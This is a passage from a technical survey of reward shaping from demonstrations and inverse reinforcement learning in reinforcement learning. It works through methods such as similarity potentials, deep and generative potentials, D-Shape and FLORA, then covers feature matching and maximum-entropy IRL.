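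In Cart Pole, Brys and colleagues used the potential both to set the agent's starting values and to shape its reward. They reason that starting values influence the agent's choices immediately, but that learning can soon erase this bias and shaping helps to maintain it.

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values suggests a more limited effect. The equivalence also holds for action-dependent potentials if the agent ranks actions by Q′ + Φ. Using a fixed potential both for shaping and as the starting values is then the same as starting at 2Φ. The doubled starting values take longer to wear off, but after that the demonstration no longer biases the agent.

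### The flat path

The similarity potential reflects where the demonstrator went and what it did there, but unlike the ideal potential V∗, it does not reflect how close each state is to success. In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, V∗ rises steadily from cell 0 to cell 3. With one demonstration that always moves right, the similarity potential of stepping right is 1 in all four cells, even though cell 3 is closer to success than cell 0.

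Brys and colleagues do not work through such a case, but the shaping rewards follow from their formulas. Stepping left has a potential of 0 everywhere, because the demonstrator never did it. For any step that does not end the episode, the shaping reward depends only on the agent's action and the one after it:

| Action | Next action | F = 0.9Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
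| right | left | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| left | right | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9 |
| left | left | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |

The demonstrated behaviour receives a small penalty at each step, while a step left followed by a step right earns 0.9. Suppose all Q estimates start at zero and the agent chooses the action with the largest estimate. If it bumps into the wall in cell 0 and then steps right, its estimate for bumping into the wall becomes positive. Its estimate for stepping right becomes negative the first time it steps right. The agent then prefers bumping into the wall, although the only demonstration goes right.

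Adding Φ back when choosing actions corrects this. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update gives −0.01 for stepping right twice and 0.09 for stepping left and then right. After the correction, the values are 0.99 and 0.09, and the agent steps right. The correction is therefore essential, but the paper omits the agents' rule for ranking actions, so it is unclear whether they applied it. The paper does give their learning and exploration rates and cites the proof by Wiewiora and colleagues.

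Setting the starting values to Φ as well does not fully protect an agent that omits the correction. Stepping right would start at 1 and stepping left at 0, so the agent would begin by following the demonstration. But the first time it explored by stepping left and then right, its estimate for stepping left would move toward 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Its estimate for stepping right would gradually fall toward 0.8.

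If the recording contained no actions, the potential could depend only on the state. Every cell in the corridor would then have a potential of 1, and a step in either direction would earn −0.1. Recorded actions distinguish the two directions only if the demonstrator took the same action on every visit to a cell. If the demonstrator turned back in cell 2 and later passed through it again, both actions there would have a potential of 1.

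Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) also describe the flat path in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, where the hint comes from a policy learned on an easier task. The obvious potential for a state-action pair is the probability that the old policy would choose that action in that state. They point out that moving between two pairs with high potential then earns very little shaping reward. They tested this potential and found it inferior to their alternative, but did not publish the numbers.

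Their alternative starts from the reward the agent should receive, which is 1 for each action the old policy would take and 0 for any other. A second value function learns from the negative of this reward, and its current estimates serve as a dynamic potential. If the agent keeps stepping right in the five-cell corridor, the potential of that action settles at −3.44, −2.71, −1.9 and −1 in cells 0 to 3. The potential now rises along the path, and each step right earns exactly 1. But this is the advice method that lost the guarantee of policy invariance.

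### The comparison with HAT

Brys and colleagues compared four learners in their demonstration experiments. The baseline used plain Q(λ), which is Q-learning with eligibility traces. A second learner added the similarity potential to Q(λ). A third used no reinforcement learning and copied the demonstrator with a decision tree. The tree was built with the C4.5 algorithm, which divides the states into regions by testing one variable at a time and assigns one action to each region.

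The remaining learner was HAT (Human-Agent Transfer), which Taylor and colleagues published in 2011. HAT also trains a classifier on the demonstrations, in this case the same kind of decision tree, and uses it to help a reinforcement learner. The tree can choose some of the agent's early actions or change the initial Q estimates. Brys and colleagues only changed the estimates, starting the tree's recommended action in every state at 1 and all others at 0. HAT and the similarity potential both give the learner a head start, but HAT first summarises the whole recording in one set of rules, while the similarity potential uses the nearest recorded example.

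For each type of demonstration, the experimenters made ten recordings and used each in ten training runs, giving 100 trials per result. Averaging over ten recordings reduces the chance that one lucky demonstration decides the outcome. But runs that share a recording are not independent tests of how well a method copes with a new demonstration. If the paper's 95% confidence intervals treat all 100 trials as independent, they are too narrow to describe performance on new demonstrations.

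### Cart Pole

In Cart Pole, the demonstrator was a trained, near-optimal agent that made 5% of its moves at random. With a 128-step demonstration, the agent with the similarity potential learned much faster than one using plain reinforcement learning. HAT did worse than the similarity potential. Brys and colleagues attribute this to HAT's decision tree, which could not learn a useful policy from so few examples. The tree also performed badly on its own.

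They varied the length of the demonstration from 1 to 4,096 steps and measured both the average score over 1,000 training episodes and the final score. The similarity potential led to near-optimal policies with demonstrations orders of magnitude shorter than the tree needed on its own. According to Brys and colleagues, just two examples can adequately demonstrate an optimal Cart Pole policy. This is plausible given the shape of the potential. If one example shows a push to the left when the pole leans left and the other shows a push to the right when it leans right, the nearest-neighbour rule extends these choices to all other states, and the bell curves are wide enough that the potential differs noticeably between the two actions in every state.

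On the longest demonstrations, HAT and the plain decision tree outperformed the similarity potential. Brys and colleagues attribute this to the random moves. A recording of 4,096 steps contains about 205 of them. Cart Pole has only two actions, so about half of these would match the demonstrator's normal choice by chance, leaving roughly 100 mistakes. Each mistake creates a bell of full height around its state. Wherever a mistake is the nearest example, the potential favours the wrong action, even if many correct examples lie only slightly further away. A decision tree is less sensitive because it assigns an action to a whole region, where the correct examples outnumber the mistakes. A longer recording makes the correct examples denser, but 5% of its moves are still random, and the additional correct examples do not cancel the mistakes because the potential depends on the nearest example,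 not on how many examples support each action.

Brys and colleagues compare this to an earlier experiment in which Sammut and colleagues trained decision trees on recordings of human pilots. The trees removed many of the pilots' small corrections and flew more smoothly than the pilots. Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to summarise a recording, and *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* found that potentials based on it can be more resilient to bad demonstrations than Gaussian ones.

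The discount factor in Cart Pole was 1, so the shaping reward for moving from one demonstrated pair to the next was zero. The paper does not specify whether the potential was zero at the end of an episode, as the guarantee requires. The experiment therefore shows that the combination of starting values and shaping worked, but not how much the shaping rewards contributed.

### Mario

The other task was a public version of Super Mario Bros. The agent earns points for collecting coins and finishing the level and loses points for getting hurt. It chooses among 12 combinations of moving, jumping and running. Brys and colleagues gave it a much simplified view of the game: whether Mario could jump, whether he was on the ground, whether he could shoot, which way he was facing, and where the nearest enemy was on a 21 × 21 grid around him. That makes about 7,000 possible states, few enough to store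 in a table.

With σ = 0.5, the value used here, moving the enemy by one cell lowers the similarity only to 0.998. Changing any of the yes-or-no variables lowers it to 0.37, the same effect as moving the enemy across the whole width of the grid. Scaling every variable to the same range therefore affects how much each one counts, even if the designer didn't intend this. For example, whether Mario is facing left may be less important than whether an enemy is right next to him.

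Each demonstration was a single run through the game. Brys and colleagues used four demonstrators:

- A poorly trained reinforcement learning agent averaged 962 points.
- A hand-written program averaged 1,250.4 points. In every state it picked at random between going right, jumping to the right, and jumping to the right while running.
- A human averaged 1,923.6 points.
- A near-optimal reinforcement learning agent averaged 2,619.4 points.

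With the worst demonstrator, the agent using the similarity potential learned much faster than the one using plain reinforcement learning, while HAT gave only a small boost at the start. Across all four demonstrators, the similarity potential did at least as well as the other methods, both on average during training and after 1,000 episodes. The final policies of the reinforcement learners were about equally good, so the similarity potential mainly sped up learning.

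The decision tree did best when copying the hand-written program and worst when copying the human, although the human scored over 50% more points. Brys and colleagues explain that humans react slowly and often pause to assess the situation, so their actions seem inconsistent when judged from the current state alone. The hand-written program was easier to summarise because its choices followed a simple pattern. A demonstrator's score is therefore a poor guide to how useful the recording is for copying.

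These results support using similarity to demonstrated states, but they are not evidence for shaping rewards. Although the paper calls the method "shaping" throughout, the agent in Mario received only starting values. Brys and colleagues report that combining these values with shaping was less effective in Mario. If the agents applied the action correction, this compared starting values of Φ and 2Φ, and Φ worked better. If they did not, the shaping rewards may have worked against the demonstrations, as in the corridor.

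Brys and colleagues also suggest that odd behaviour in this task may arise because the agent's simplified view leaves out most of the screen. The same observation can then lead to very different outcomes, depending on details the agent cannot see. This makes the task non-Markov from the agent's point of view, so the usual convergence proofs do not apply.

### Choices left to the designer

Brys and colleagues say that the method needs tuning before it can be used. The designer has to choose Σ and the height of the potential, and decide whether to use the potential for shaping, for starting values or for both. They chose their algorithms' settings by hand after preliminary experiments. The best way to use the potential differed between their two tasks.

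Σ determines how close a state must be to a recorded example for that example to influence the agent. If the Gaussians are too narrow, most states have a potential near zero for every action, and the agent has no guidance as soon as it leaves the recorded path. If they are too wide, the agent applies the demonstrator's choices in situations where they may be wrong. A single σ also gives every state variable the same width. Brys and colleagues suggest learning the distance measure from data instead of setting Σ by hand.

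The potential's height was always 1 in their experiments, but its effect depends on the size of the task's rewards. If the agent in Mario received raw points as its reward, a reward of 100 points would change an estimate by 1 at the learning rate they used, 0.01. That is as much as the entire potential. In a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the same potential would matter for much longer. To reduce the need for tuning, they propose training several learners in parallel with different shapings and starting values, then combining the learners' choices.

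### Formula search in finance

The method depends on distance being a sensible measure of similarity. *Learning from Expert Factors* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to a task where that assumption fails. The agent writes formulas that predict stock returns, one symbol at a time. It receives its reward, the correlation between predicted and actual returns, only when the formula is complete. The demonstrations are formulas written by experts.

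To measure the distance between two formulas, a program must first turn their symbols into numbers. In Zhao and colleagues' numbering, the function that returns the larger of two values is 6 and the one that returns the smaller is 7. Swapping one for the other moves a formula only a short distance but can reverse its meaning. Conversely, if "close" is the closing price, (close + 1)² and close² + 2·close + 1 always give the same value, but their symbol sequences are far apart.

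Zhao and colleagues therefore replace distance with exact matching. The potential of an unfinished formula of length t is the share of length-t pieces of expert formulas that are identical to it. The shaping reward is the change in this share when the agent adds a symbol. They set γ = 1 because discounting favours short formulas. With γ = 0.9, a formula with one extra symbol needs about 11% more reward to give the same return. Discounting also affects an unshaped agent this way, so the problem is not specific to similarity potentials.

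The potential usually falls along an expert's path, because long matches are rarer than short ones. If the agent's first symbol matches 10% of the one-symbol pieces and its first two symbols match 2% of the two-symbol pieces, the agent receives a shaping reward of −0.08 for the second symbol. If the second symbol matches nothing, the reward is −0.1, so following an expert is penalized only slightly less than departing from one.

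The end of the episode causes a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues' proof of policy invariance leaves out the potential of the finished formula, but their definition doesn't require that potential to be zero. A finished formula that matches 10% of the expert pieces of its length would keep a bonus of 0.1. The best methods in their tests reached correlations of only about 0.05 to 0.07, so the bonus for copying could outweigh the reward for predicting well.

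During training on six stock indices, Zhao and colleagues' method improved the rank correlation by 9.29% over existing potential-based methods. Some of this gain came from a separate change, subtracting a running average from the rewards, since removing it made the results worse. On later data, the method had no clear advantage over the best rivals. Its correlation was 0.0571 on the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies, compared with 0.0588 for the best rival, and 0.0717 on the CSI 500 index of medium-sized companies, compared with 0.0708. Its standard deviations across five runs were about 0.01, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim a significant difference.

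Another weakness of the comparison with distance-based shaping is that Zhao and colleagues define the baseline's potential as the Euclidean distance to the expert formulas, which grows as the agent moves away from them. A similarity potential should shrink as the agent moves away. If their code matches the printed formula, the baseline steered the agent away from the demonstrations, so outperforming it is weak evidence against the method of Brys and colleagues.

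## Potentials fitted by neural networks, including from raw pixels

The similarity potential of Brys and colleagues compares the agent's state with stored examples. This works for the four numbers that describe a cart and its pole, but not for camera images. An 84 × 84 greyscale image has 7,056 variables. If two pictures of the same scene differ by 0.05 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared distance between them is 7,056 × 0.0025, or about 17.6. With σ = 0.2, the value used for Cart Pole, their similarity is about 10⁻¹⁹.

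A larger σ would raise that number, but pixel distance would still be a poor guide to the task. Once an object on a plain background has moved by its own width, moving it further no longer changes the distance. An image of a gripper that has just missed a handle is as far from the demonstrated image as one of a gripper on the other side of the table. A designer can avoid this by hand-coding features, such as the gap between gripper and handle, but must do this again for every task. A neural network can learn the features from the demonstrations instead.

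### A convolutional potential

Hussein, Elyan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reward Shaping from Demonstrations*, train a convolutional network P, which detects local patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. P takes an image s and outputs one number for each action. They train it on the demonstrated images, each with a one-hot label, which is a list with a 1 for the demonstrated action and a 0 for every other action. After training, they no longer need to store or search the demonstrations.

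A classifier would normally end with a softmax function, which converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Hussein and colleagues use a linear output instead, to avoid sharp potential estimates for images that were not in the training data. The shaping reward is

F = γ max P(s′, a′) − max P(s, a)

where each maximum is over the actions. They add F to the reward of a DQN agent, whose own network has the same design as P.

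Taking the maximum turns P into a potential that depends only on the state, Φ(s) = max P(s, a). The agent can therefore choose the action with the largest Q estimate, without the correction that action-dependent potentials require. But the maximum does not record which action the demonstrator took. If the demonstrator stepped right in some cell, the output for "right" is about 1 and the others are about 0, but the maximum would also be about 1 if the demonstrator had stepped left.

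The resulting potential is again flat along the demonstrated route, with a value of 1. With γ = 0.99, a step along the route earns −0.01 in either direction. If a cell beside the route has a potential of 0.4, stepping into it earns 0.99 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.604, and stepping back earns 0.99 − 0.4 = 0.59. The shaping reward can therefore keep the agent close to the route, but it does not indicate which way to go along it. In the largest test the route was 57 steps long, and an agent that wandered along it at random would need 57 × 58 = 3,306 steps on average to reach the end.

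### Pictures of numbers

Hussein and colleagues tested the method on grids of 5 × 5, 15 × 15 and 30 × 30 cells. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, which ends the episode, and −1 for trying to step off the grid, which leaves it where it was. The cells are numbered, and the agent's only input is an 84 × 84 pixel picture of its current cell's number.

This is a limited test of learning from pixels. Each cell always has the same picture, so the network does not have to recognise the same situation from another angle or in different light. Cells with similar pictures also aren't necessarily close together. If the numbering runs row by row on the 30 × 30 grid, cells 88 and 118 are neighbours, while the pictures for 88 and 83 look more alike but their cells are five steps apart. Away from the route, the potential therefore depends more on the shapes of the digits than on the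 distance to the route.

The demonstrations were five runs of a deterministic optimal policy. The start and the target were fixed, and the paper mentions no randomness in the moves, so the five runs were probably identical. In that case, the training data for the largest grid, which has 900 cells, contained 57 different pictures.

Hussein and colleagues trained the agents for 1,000 epochs, tested them after each one, and plotted the running total of successful tests. The shaped agent found a stable solution sooner than plain DQN, and its advantage grew with grid size. Both agents used a new rule for updating DQN's target network, a copy of the Q network that supplies the value estimates for the next state. The advantage remained when both agents instead updated this copy every 500 steps.

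Another experiment reduced exploration. DQN usually starts with entirely random actions and gradually lowers their share, here to 10%. When both agents started with 40% random actions, plain DQN did much worse on the 30 × 30 grid, while the shaped agent still learned quickly and stably.

These results appear only as curves, and the paper does not mention repeated training runs. It also does not compare the method with another that uses the demonstrations. The obvious one is to skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the largest P. If the network fits its training pictures, this policy starts on the demonstrated route and follows it to the target every time.

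### The missing reward on the last step

Hussein and colleagues' printed algorithm omits F on the step that ends the episode, instead of setting the terminal potential to zero. In an episode of n steps, the remaining shaping rewards add up to

γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) − Φ(s₀)

Grześ once proposed this omission and later rejected it. The omission leaves the agent with a bonus of γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁), which depends on the last cell before the episode ends.

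In this task the bonus is probably harmless, because an episode can end only at the target. If the agent never tries to leave the grid, its return is γⁿ⁻¹(1 + Φ(sₙ₋₁)) minus a constant, so short routes that enter the target from a cell with a high potential earn more. The demonstrated route is as short as any, and its last cell before the target has a potential of about 1, so it should remain optimal.

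Policy invariance still fails in a minor way. Suppose the agent is next to the target, but not in the cell from which the demonstrator entered it. With γ = 0.99, entering directly is worth 1. Walking around to enter from the demonstrator's side takes three steps and is worth 0.99² × 2 − Φ(s). The detour is better whenever the potential of the agent's cell, Φ(s), is below 0.96. It adds two steps but does not affect the test score, which measures only whether the agent arrives.

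The omission would matter more if failures also ended the episode. Suppose stepping off the grid ended the episode with a reward of −1, and the agent is in a demonstrated cell at the edge. The learned value of stepping off would be −1, while shaping would lower the value of every other action by Φ(s), which is about 1 here. Stepping off would therefore look about as good as an action originally worth 0, and the punishment would have no effect.

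### A probability model of the demonstrations

Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, keep the information about actions. They train a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training data, on the demonstrated pairs of state and action. They tried two kinds of model:

- A normalizing flow starts from a bell curve and passes it through a series of invertible functions. Training adjusts these functions until the demonstrated pairs have a high probability density p(s, a). The potential is Φ(s, a) = c log(p(s, a) + ε), where c sets the scale and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm from going to minus infinity.
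- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator produces fake pairs, and the discriminator D learns to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to fake ones. The potential is Φ(s, a) = c D(s, a).

The flow's potential has two advantages over the similarity potential. Because a density reflects how often the demonstrator made a choice, one stray move among a hundred consistent ones should have less influence. The logarithm also helps far from the demonstrations, where a Gaussian similarity is almost exactly zero but the logarithm of a bell-shaped density keeps falling with distance until ε dominates.

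Wu and colleagues explicitly include the correction for action-dependent potentials, so their agents choose actions by Q′ + Φ. The agents control robot arms with continuous actions, so they cannot compare every possible action. Wu and colleagues use TD3, an algorithm that trains a separate policy network alongside its value estimates, and train the policy network to maximise Q′ + Φ. They also train this network on states from the demonstrations, so the demonstrations help through this training as well as through shaping.

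In simulation, the agents had to insert a peg into a hole or move an object to a target. The reward was 0 in a successful position and −1 otherwise, and every episode lasted 40 steps. With near-optimal demonstrations, the flow agents learned both tasks, and the GAN agents succeeded with four of five random seeds. TD3 on its own never found the goal, and behaviour cloning succeeded only from some starting positions.

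Another test used deliberately poor demonstrations on a simplified two-dimensional peg task. Some raised the peg much too high before inserting it, and others pushed it away from the best path in places the path had to cross. Both shaping methods still found the optimal policy. The main baseline was TD3 with an added penalty for deviating from the demonstrated actions. Its performance depended on λ, the weight of the environment reward relative to this penalty. It converged to a poor policy with λ = 0.0001 and did much better with λ = 0.01.

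The theory predicts this difference, because the penalty changes what the agent optimises and a potential with the correction does not. But this depends on good estimates of Q′ and on a policy network that finds the maximum of Q′ + Φ. Wu and colleagues warn that a potential with sharp peaks around the demonstrated pairs can trap the network at a local maximum, so the designer has to tune how smooth the model is.

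Wu and colleagues also tested the GAN potential on a real Franka robot arm with seven joints. The peg always started in the same place, and the agent received an intermediate reward of −0.5 for holding it above the hole. TD3 alone never found the hole. The shaped agent found a good policy in about 200 episodes, but its performance later declined. They explain that the agent was trying to shorten the path to save time, so the peg hit the holder more often. They suggest adding a contact penalty to the environment reward.

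None of these potentials used images, and state and action together had around 30 variables. Wu and colleagues expect flows to be very slow on images but consider GANs suitable because they can generate realistic high-resolution faces.

### Adding a goal to restore direction

Like the similarity potential, a model of typical behaviour does not measure progress. But a recording also contains the order of the states. Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, use this order, and need only one demonstration without actions. At each time step, they append the demonstrator's next state to the agent's own state as a goal g. The potential is minus the distance to that goal:

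Φ([s, g]) = −d(s, g)

The five-cell corridor shows how this gives a direction. Suppose the demonstrator moves one cell right per step and γ = 1. After one step the agent is in cell 1 and its goal is cell 2, so the potential is −1.

| Agent's next step | New cell | New goal | New potential | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 3 | −3 | −2 |

A similarity potential without actions would give the same reward for both steps.

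Wang and colleagues include the time step in the state, so the potential is still a function of the state even though the goal changes with time, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies. They also set the potential of terminal states to zero. The environment reward does not depend on the goal, so the best actions in a state are the same for every goal. They use this to prove that an optimal policy for the extended task remains optimal in the original one, whichever training goals the agent receives when it acts.

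Adding a goal gives the agent more to learn, because it now needs a separate Q estimate for each combination of state, goal and action. Wang and colleagues therefore reuse each experience with other goals, an idea from hindsight experience replay (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), which treats a failed attempt to reach one place as a successful attempt to reach another. For a step the agent made, D-Shape picks two consecutive states from the same episode and substitutes them for the old and new goals. It then recomputes the shaping reward and leaves the environment reward unchanged. The experiments used three substitutions per step, and using more did not help.

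The tests used open grids of 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 30 × 30 cells, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reached the opposite corner. All agents used tabular Q-learning, and each curve averaged 30 training runs. With an optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than plain Q-learning and every other method in the comparison. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method and found that much of the gain came from shaping and the rest from substituting goals. Appending the goal without either was no better than plain Q-learning.

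One baseline, a version of Brys and colleagues' similarity potential without actions, was weak. Its tuned width was σ = 10, with coordinates scaled to run from 0 to 1. The demonstration followed two edges of the grid, so even the farthest corner was only a distance of 1 from it and had a similarity of about 0.95. The potential therefore varied by only about 0.05 over the whole grid, compared with a reward of −1 for each step. The tuning also tried much narrower bell curves, so similarity based on states alone may not have been much help in this task.

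Wang and colleagues also used demonstrations that ended up to 6 cells from the goal on the two smaller grids and up to 12 on the largest. D-Shape still converged to the optimal return. An agent that received the negative distance to the demonstrator's next state as a direct reward also converged to the optimal return, but it learned more slowly. When they raised the weight of this direct reward from 1 to 25, that agent moved away from the optimal return. D-Shape also worked with demonstrations that paused in each state or had states missing.

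The method needs a meaningful measure of distance between states. On an open grid, the number of cells between two positions is close to an ideal measure. Wang and colleagues did not test the method with obstacles, continuous states or images, and they expect that continuous tasks may require a learned representation of the goal.

### Body positions from video

When the demonstrations are videos of people moving, the potential can be based on the distance between the agent's body position and the person's. In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) trained a simulated two-legged body to run. They marked the positions of the knees and feet in online videos by hand and gave the agent a higher potential the closer its limbs were to these positions. The environment reward was the distance covered minus muscle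 strain. After 12 hours of training, the shaped agent ran twice as fast as a strong baseline.

When the demonstrator was a weak simulated runner, the shaped agent learned about as fast as the baseline for the first 12 hours. After 20 hours, it ran more than twice as fast as its demonstrator. An earlier version by Malysheva, Shpilman and Kudenko, *Learning to Run with Reward Shaping from Video Data*, gives the best potential for each body part as 1/(dx² + dy²), where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances from its position in the video. This potential grows without limit as the distance shrinks, from 100 at a distance of 0.1 to 10,000 at 0.01. The invariance theorem requires a bounded potential, but neither version mentions a cap.

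### Recent methods

More recent potentials often estimate progress directly. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on successful runs to predict t/n at step t of an n-step run. The researchers chose this label based on a comparison with three others, including γⁿ⁻ᵗ, which is close to V∗ when the only reward comes at the end of the run. One possible reason for the result is that γⁿ⁻ᵗ, like the ideal potential, gives correct steps a shaping reward of zero, while t/n gives early correct steps a positive reward.

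*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a progress model trained on more than 3,400 hours of video and adapts it to a new task with one demonstration. With shaping based on this model, a real robot's success rate rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results from a few recordings. Its method, FLORA, learns a potential from five video demonstrations and adds it to a sparse reward for success. Neural networks locate the gripper and the relevant objects in the images and track points on them in three dimensions. A short program then converts the points' positions into a progress score. A language model writes and revises the program, and a separate search tunes its numerical constants. The search favours programs whose score rises during a demonstration and gives few negative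 shaping rewards.

FLORA also rewards milestones. It divides the range of the potential into levels, records the highest level reached so far and adds a second potential based on this record. Xu and colleagues added it because a robot that lifts an object and then drops it would otherwise receive almost the same total shaping reward as one that never grasped it. But their theorem has no condition for the end of an episode. If the terminal potential is zero, the last step cancels the milestone bonus, and both robots again receive the same total. If it is not zero, the bonus remains but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. This is probably harmless in their tasks, since a successful attempt should also reach the highest milestone.

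On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, FLORA reached a success rate of 96% on four simple tasks and 42% on four difficult ones, where the best competitor achieved little more than half as much. ReWiND, the strongest competitor in simulation, is a reward model trained on the same demonstrations and a large collection of robot recordings. In a second experiment, a real Franka arm was trained on three tasks and its successes were counted in 20 attempts.

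| Task | Training time | Sparse reward only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Opening a box | 60 minutes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg | 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

On the two easier tasks, ReWiND caught up within 40 minutes, so FLORA's advantage there was faster learning. The difference was larger when Xu and colleagues changed the box task without retraining the reward models. They moved the box, turned the camera by almost 45 degrees or used a different box. After 30 minutes of training in each of five variants, the robot succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts with FLORA. With ReWiND, it succeeded in 10 attempts in the easiest variant and at most 2 in the others.

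Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a transformer trained on the same tracked points. On new successful runs, the transformer's score tracked elapsed time slightly better than the program's (rank correlation 0.99 versus 0.97). They then used each to rank a mixture of successful, partly successful and random runs. The transformer's ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the simulator's detailed reward, compared with 0.80 for the program's. All five demonstrations were successes, so a network could fit them by learning how a successful run unfolds, without learning to give failures a low score. This matters because the potential is most useful early in reinforcement learning, when most of the agent's runs fail.

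## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to infer a reward function that captures what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A potential fitted to demonstrations describes only where the demonstrator went and, at best, how far along the task each state is. An agent can then train on the reward inferred by IRL in situations that the demonstrator never met.

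*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates the appeal of inferring a reward with the example of highway driving. A good driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, distance from the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng doubt that they could write down the right weight for each of these, even though they can drive. Repeating a recorded drive would not work because the traffic is different every time, but a reward with the right weights would still apply.

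### The reward that explains everything

Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They start with a Markov decision process without its reward function, and either a demonstrator's policy or a set of trajectories from that policy. IRL papers call the demonstrator the expert. The task is to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

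Suppose the reward depends only on the current state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so actions differ only in where they lead. As Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal exactly when

Σ T(s, π(s), s′)V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)

for every state s and every action a. Both sums run over the possible next states s′, and V is the value function of π. The expert's action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

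If the reward is zero everywhere, V is also zero everywhere, so both sides of the condition are zero and it holds for any policy. The zero reward therefore explains careful and reckless driving equally well, as does any constant reward in a task that never ends.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In the five-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9 and an expert who always steps right, a reward of 1 for entering cell 4 makes stepping right better than stepping left by 0.073 to 0.19, depending on the cell. With the zero reward, the gap is 0 in every cell, so the remedy rules it out. Doubling the reward would double the gaps, so the method must also limit the size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the resulting linear program and its penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards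 that are zero in most states.

These are reasonable preferences, but they come from the designer. The demonstrations would fit many other rewards just as well.

### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by aiming for a different guarantee. Their method may return the wrong reward, but the agent will perform about as well as the expert under the right one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

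R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_k f_k(s)

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The designer chooses the features, and the weights are unknown.

The feature expectation μᵢ of a policy is the expected discounted sum of feature i along its trajectories. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy is

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_k μ_k

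Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return, whatever the weights. If their expectations are close, their returns are close too. Suppose the features are "in the middle lane" and "too close to the car in front", and γ = 0.99, so a feature that is always 1 has an expectation of 100. The expert's expectations are 80 and 5, and the agent's are 79 and 5.5. Under the limit on the weights, the expert's and agent's returns can differ by at most 1. Abbeel and Ng's general bound is the straight-line distance between the two lists of expectations, which is about 1.1 here.

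Their algorithm finds a matching policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for these weights, compute its feature expectations and return to step 2.

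The algorithm produces a set of policies. At least one is as good as the expert under the true weights, within the tolerance, but nobody knows which one because the true weights are unknown. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the agent can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature expectations match the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of iterations stays manageable and calculated how many demonstrations are enough. Their formula is a worst-case bound and gives large numbers. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, about 100,000 trajectories are enough to guarantee with 95% probability that the agent's return falls short of the expert's by at most 10% of the largest possible return.

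The guarantee covers the agent's performance in the environment where it learned, but not the weights, so a designer can't rely on it when reusing them elsewhere. If the features are incomplete, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error that a weighted sum of them makes in representing the true reward.

### The maximum-entropy model

Many different mixtures of policies can match the expert's feature expectations. To resolve this ambiguity, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the expert's paths as a probability distribution. Of all the distributions that match the expert's average feature counts, they chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. This distribution favours some paths over others only as far as the match requires.

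The formula is easiest to derive in a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome. Let f(ζ) be the list of feature counts along a path ζ, let f̃ be the expert's average, and write w · f(ζ) for the weighted sum of the counts. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) subject to two constraints: the average of f(ζ) under P must equal f̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, introduces one unknown for each constraint. Call the unknowns w for the features and η for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

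−ln P(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + η = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w · f(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers w act as reward weights, and w · f(ζ) is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

Suppose an expert can take route A or route B to work, and takes A on 8 days out of 10 and B on the other two. The model has to satisfy

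exp(R_A − R_B) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

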